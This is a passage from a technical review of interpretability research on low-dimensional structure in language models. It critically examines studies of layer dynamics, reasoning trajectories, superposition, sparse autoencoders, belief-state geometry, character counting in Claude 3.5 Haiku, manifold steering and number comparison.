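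The main weakness is that Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token. Attention could then draw only on that token, so the matrices leave out how context shapes the computation. Even a correct count of seven would describe only sensitivity to tiny changes, and the model could be sensitive in different directions for different texts. It could have few sensitive directions for each text and still use thousands overall.

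The study also reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which correspond to rotations, and concludes that trained transformers pass information through rotating patterns. But a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers has on average only about √(2 × 4,096/π), or 51, real eigenvalues, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex. The reported share therefore does not distinguish a trained transformer from a random matrix.

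A more informative test separated each matrix into its eigenvalues and a remainder through which some patterns feed others, much like the feedforward chain in the linear memory task. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the remainder and kept only the eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. When they doubled the remainder, the rank fell to 2.5. Replacing the remainder with random numbers of the same overall size raised the rank to 216, so the remainder's effect on rank depends on its learned structure. An analyst who looked only at eigenvalues would miss this effect. The researchers changed only the linearised maps, not the running model, so nobody knows how these changes would affect its predictions.

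Nishikawa and colleagues intervened in a small GPT-style network while it was running. They suppressed the information that attention brings in from other positions, from a chosen layer onward, and measured how the predictions changed. Starting at a later layer generally changed the predictions less, though the effect varied between tokens. They conclude that attention first selects a region of states and the feed-forward networks then refine the result. This is plausible, but starting later also means suppressing attention in fewer layers, which should reduce the effect anyway.

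### Reasoning as a path through generated tokens

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) treats each generated token as a time step and the final layer's vector as the state. It covers more than 25,000 step-by-step answers in law, science, programming and mathematics from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. In law, the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. Anderson calls this drop "crystallization" and argues that scale restructures legal reasoning.

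According to the study's methods, however, these components come from the last token of each prompt, before the model has generated any reasoning, so they describe how the questions differ rather than how the reasoning progresses. The low figures for programming, 92 and 115, also have a simpler explanation, since there were only 164 programming problems and 164 points cannot span more than 163 dimensions.

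Anderson did measure movement in another test, which compared the direction of each step with that of the next. The average cosine was about −0.4 in every subject and both models, so the path zigzags. The proposed explanation is that attention and feed-forward layers pull in opposing directions. But suppose the states were unrelated points scattered around an average, with total variance V. The middle state ends one step and begins the next, so

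(h₁ − h₀) · (h₂ − h₁)

averages −V. Each step has an average squared length of 2V, which makes the cosine about −0.5. A random walk would give 0. The measured value is therefore closer to that of unrelated points than to that of a continuous path, perhaps because the final layer mainly reflects the next token, which changes from word to word.

In another experiment, Anderson trained a network to predict the final state directly from the initial state and the first step. A separate decoder then identified the correct answer on a legal task 63.6% of the time, ten percentage points above the baseline. The initial state may already have contained much of the answer, in which case this result is little evidence about the dynamics in between.

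Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, used more widely spaced moments, recording Llama 3.1 8B's activity just before it began each numbered step of a mathematics problem. A linear classifier could identify the step from this activity, usually with more than 90% accuracy, whereas classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 59%. Correct and incorrect solutions followed similar paths at first and diverged near the end. A classifier using the late part of the path distinguished them with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and features of the model's token predictions gave 0.77, so the activity contained information that these simpler measures did not.

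They then used the path to change the model's answers. They averaged the states from correct solutions at each step, in a low-dimensional space found by principal component analysis. When a new solution strayed too far from this average path, they pushed the model's activity back towards it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that took six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those that took seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. The seven-step percentages match 44 and 49 correct answers out of 65, so the seven-step gain may come from only five problems. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from finishing. Moderate pushes changed the length of its reasoning with little effect on accuracy, while strong ones sent it into repetitive loops.

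### Evidence that reaches the output

The studies differ in their controls and in whether anyone checked the effect of an intervention on the model's output.

| Study | Time | Main comparison | Intervention tested on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025 | Layers | Shuffled layers | No |
| Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026 | Layers | Untrained network | No |
| Kayal and Dashti | Layers | Copying the previous state | No |
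| Jacobs and colleagues | Layers | Original and untrained networks | Yes, replaced layers |
| Nishikawa and colleagues | Layers | Unaltered model | Yes, suppressed attention |
| Anderson | Tokens | Initial and average final states | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Tokens | Shuffled labels and simpler predictors | Yes, steered activity |

The steering experiment comes closest to the practical version of the inference, because the researchers found a low-dimensional description and used it to change a language model's answers. But their average path is a list of typical positions, one for each step. It does not predict the model's next state from its current one, as a dynamical rule would. The repeated blocks of Jacobs and colleagues provide such a rule, but applying it requires the full state. An explanation like those for small recurrent networks would need both a few variables and a rule that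 predicts how they change, and none of these studies provides both for a language model.

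## Low-dimensional structure in language models with many features

To continue an arbitrary text, a language model has to track the topic, the grammar of the sentence, who is speaking, which brackets are open and much else, so arguments from simple tasks do not directly apply. A network may need only a few dimensions to make a two-way choice but thousands to continue text, much as activity in mouse visual cortex had far more dimensions when the mice viewed photographs than when they viewed gratings. But the part of the activity that represents any one variable could still be low-dimensional.

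### A thousand circles in one stream

Suppose that a model tracks 1,000 independent variables, each cyclical like the days of the week. It represents each variable as a point on a circle of radius 1, in a plane at right angles to all the others. Together the circles take up 2,000 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. A single angle locates each variable on its circle, but the activity as a whole has an intrinsic dimension of 1,000. If every angle is equally likely, its participation ratio is 2,000.

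Principal component analysis of ordinary text would not reveal any of these circles. All 2,000 axes carry the same variance, so the method cannot separate the plane of one circle from a mixture of several, and its first two components hold only 0.1% of the total. To find the weekday circle, a researcher has to look for it specifically, for example by averaging the states for each day of the week. With 100,000 states per day, the other 999 circles would mostly cancel, leaving a random error of about a tenth of the weekday circle's radius. The plot would look simple only because the averaging had removed most of the other variation.

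The circle might also not be enough to predict the weekday's next value, because that value might depend on the other 999 variables.

A model's activity can have a low intrinsic dimension and still fill many axes in total, because intrinsic dimension describes how activity varies near a given state. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimates that the activity of six small models has an intrinsic dimension of only 1–3% of the size of the stream, which would be 10 to 30 in a stream of 1,000. If a typical passage involves only 20 of the 1,000 variables and the rest contribute nothing, the activity near any one state varies in about 20 ways, while the activity over all texts still fills 2,000 axes.

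### Superposition

With 3,000 circles, the model would need 6,000 dimensions, more than the stream has. *Superposition* is the proposal that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described it in 2022 for features that each have a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to curved surfaces, where superposition occurs when the dimensions each surface needs add up to more than the stream has.

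A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Among the five billion pairs formed by 100,000 random directions, on average fewer than one has a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value.

Superposition causes interference between features. Suppose k features are active with strength 1, and the model reads one of them by projecting the state onto its direction. The other features add an error of about √k/64. With 50 active features the error is 0.11, which is tolerable, but with 4,000 it is 0.99, about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

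This is the reasoning behind *sparse autoencoders*, a common tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder approximates each state x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

where the d's are c learned directions, with c usually much larger than the size of the stream, and the z's are strengths that cannot be negative. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction in which almost all the z's are zero. Researchers choose c in advance, so a dictionary of ten million features does not show that a model has ten million variables.

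### Beliefs about a hidden process

The clearest predictions of low-dimensional structure in transformers come from artificial data whose source the researchers control. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. To predict the tokens well, an observer has to work out the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. These probabilities are the observer's *belief state*.

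One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts partway through gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random digit that happened to be 1 (probability 1/6). The random digit therefore comes next with probability 2/3, and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random digit, and the observer can be certain that a 0 comes next. In general, if η lists the current probabilities and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of each move that emits token x, the new belief is

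η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

This is low-dimensional dynamics in the full sense, because there are only a few variables and a rule for how they change. The beliefs are three probabilities that sum to 1, so any two determine the third, and the possible beliefs lie in a flat triangle.

For a three-state process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal within this triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activity to the correct beliefs, and its outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and was still clear when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

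The researchers used a second process to test whether the transformer represented more than its prediction of the next token. In the simpler example above, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after "01" and after "10". The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case but has a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. The second process has 36 beliefs, many of which share a next-token prediction in this way. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The full pattern was missing from the final layer and appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

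These results show that the beliefs are represented linearly, but not how the layers compute them. A transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens, so it may compute each belief from scratch instead of updating the previous one. The formula would then correctly predict how the represented belief changes from token to token without describing how the model computes it.

### Five processes at once

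A single three-state process is as simple as the tasks in neuroscience laboratories, so Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes in parallel and merged their outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as having five parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state with two free numbers. A transformer could track every combination of the hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or give each process its own two-dimensional subspace, which takes 10.

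Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variance in the activity. After training, 11 were enough, which is close to the prediction for separate subspaces and far from the 135 expected for the joint version. The leading two dimensions for each process became nearly perpendicular to those for the others. The main network's stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint version, but networks with 480 also kept the processes separate.

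Separate subspaces lose no information here, because each process's state can be tracked separately once the token is known. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about different processes depend on one another, so separate subspaces lose useful information. The networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When many tokens were replaced, the networks later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better.

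This is good evidence that training favours separate low-dimensional parts, at least at first. The number of dimensions this saves grows quickly with the number of parts. A thousand three-state processes would need 2,000 dimensions in separate subspaces, but 3¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 if represented jointly. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that large language models face the same pressure. However, the researchers built these data from parts, and the variables behind ordinary text may depend on one another in ways that make them harder to separate.

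### How a commercial model counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a low-dimensional structure in Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Tokens come without character counts, so the model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

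The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's early activity for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components held 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, not 95% of the activity itself. The averages lie along a twisting curve, so the count has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of about 6. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and giving each count its own axis would take 150 dimensions.

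The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. A simplified version puts count i at angle iθ on a circle and width k at angle kθ. If an attention head rotates the count by a further angle εθ, the match between the two is

cos((k − i − ε)θ)

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. If each number were a position on a single line, the corresponding product would grow with i × k and would have no peak at any particular difference. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align the two curves with an offset in this way. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together gave a precise estimate.

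Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the subspace that represents the character count had a large effect on predictions only where a line break came next. In a line with 42 characters, replacing the average activity for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when only the six leading dimensions were replaced. For this behaviour, the researchers therefore ran the kind of test that the fourth premise requires.

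The account also predicted a failure that the shape of the curve alone would not have suggested. The prediction came from studying the attention heads. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend instead to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads away from the line break and disrupted the model's line-break prediction, while most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

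Other quantities do not always produce similar curves. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tests bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three smaller models. One-dimensional curves appeared when the model could compute the quantity from the identity of individual tokens. Quantities that required combining information across positions, or extracting meaning, produced higher-dimensional or incoherent patterns.

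### Steering along a curve

If the activity representing a variable lies on a curve, a researcher can change the variable by moving the activity along the curve or straight from one point to another. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activity at layer 28 for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they replaced the model's activity with 50 successive points on the way from one answer to another.

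If the weekdays lie on a perfect circle, two days that are three apart are separated by 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is near the centre, at 22% of the radius, where no day is clearly represented. In the experiment, steering along a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, while steering along the curve moved it through the days in order.

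To measure the difference, the researchers added up how far the output probabilities strayed from the curve of natural outputs. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activity that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs, and measured how closely the activity they found followed the original activity curve.

| Task | Departure from natural outputs: curve | Departure: straight line | Fit to activity curve: reverse search (R²) | Fit: straight line (R²) |
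|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve reduced the departure by a factor of 2.8 on average. Some of this advantage comes from the method itself, because the curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through or close to the average activity for Wednesday, where the model is expected to answer "Wednesday". The reverse search is more informative because it started from the outputs and could have found a different route, although it was limited to 32 dimensions chosen from natural activity.

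The two methods also start and end at the same points, so the choice of path matters only for the intermediate values. The researchers imposed the path, and it does not describe how the model's activity changes by itself from layer to layer or from token to token.

Wurgaft and colleagues chose variables whose values have a known order and are also the possible answers. They acknowledge that concepts such as refusal or flattery may be harder to analyse this way, because nobody knows in advance what shape to fit.

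### Manifolds or sparse features as the units of explanation

Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the coordinates along such manifolds are the right units for explaining what causes a model's behaviour. This is close to the Hopfieldian view in neuroscience, in which an individual neuron matters through its contribution to the population. The alternative, closer to the Sherringtonian view, is to treat sparse features as the units and explain behaviour by the circuits that connect them.

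The character count can be described as a curve or as a set of features. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts, like hippocampal place cells along a track. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. They prefer the curve where it is available, because a list of features and their interactions makes a simple operation such as a rotation look complicated.

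Bhalla and colleagues looked for this kind of structure with five types of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing a curve took far more features than the number of straight axes it needs, and many of the features overlapped, although three features could in principle span a curve that needs three axes. For calendar years, some features were active for one year in every ten and others for a whole decade. No single feature revealed the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that changing one feature alone tends to push the activity off it.

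This favours manifolds for concepts that vary continuously, but the test is partly circular. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, not few features per curve. Ten features with two active at once meet that goal well, even though they outnumber the curve's six axes. Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, so the division is not simply arbitrary.

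The five-process experiment is harder to reconcile with sparse features. Every process is active at every token, and similar directions within a process's subspace represent similar predictions. Extra dimensions would not make those directions perpendicular, because their closeness reflects how similar the predictions are. Under superposition, such overlap is an unwanted effect of having too few dimensions.

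The strongest argument for sparse features is that they help researchers find variables nobody had thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They could fit the curves only after sparse features had led them to the count, the line width and the heads that compare the two. They relied on features throughout for the parts of the computation concerned with meaning, such as choosing the next word.

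Many concepts also have no obvious coordinate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns one direction to each token in a model's vocabulary, based on how strongly activity along that direction promotes the token on average. The directions stand for concepts such as "fake" or "leverage", which have no natural order. There are more directions than dimensions, but few are strongly active at once. Suppressing this part of the activity left the model able to write fluently, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

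Bhalla and colleagues used a combined method. They grouped features by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another, after allowing for how often each was active. This recovered known structures for temperature and colour, and revealed an unfamiliar one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

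### A curved representation and a linear computation

Knowing the shape of a variable's representation is not enough to tell how the model uses it. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, picks the larger of two numbers. Although its representations of numbers are curved, the model mostly uses a single direction for each number, rather than rotating one curve against another as Claude does with line widths.

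An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second and adds it along a nearly perpendicular direction. The two numbers then form a plane on which a straight line separates the cases where the first is larger from the rest. Individual neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later neurons combine the results. Moving the activity within this plane changed the model's answers as predicted. The explanation uses two variables, but it also needs a particular attention head and a dozen neurons, so it draws on both views.

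A smaller model shows why a curve might exist even though a comparison uses only a line. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. It has to select the largest number and then identify which number it selected. Each of the 1,000 numbers has a vector E, which one can split into a part along a common direction p and a remainder r:

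E_i = a_i p + r_i

The attention that number i pays to number j depends on

E_i · E_j = a_i a_j + r_i · r_j

If the first term dominates and a grows with the number, larger numbers receive more attention. The direction p alone could support this selection, but then all the vectors would point the same way and the model's output weights could not distinguish the numbers. The curved remainder makes them distinguishable.

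The researchers tested this division by replacing either the part of a number's vector along p or the remainder with the corresponding part of a larger number's vector. Replacing the remainder changed which number the model reported at 92% of the relevant positions and changed the selection at under 3%. Replacing the part along p changed the selection at 40% and the reported number at under 1%. The 40% figure shows that the division is imperfect, especially for numbers close together.

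A linear decoder read the numbers from this model almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but its direction had a cosine of only 0.22 with p, the direction the model uses to compare numbers. If the model's state had been pushed along the decoder's direction, less than 5% of the push's squared length would therefore have been along p.
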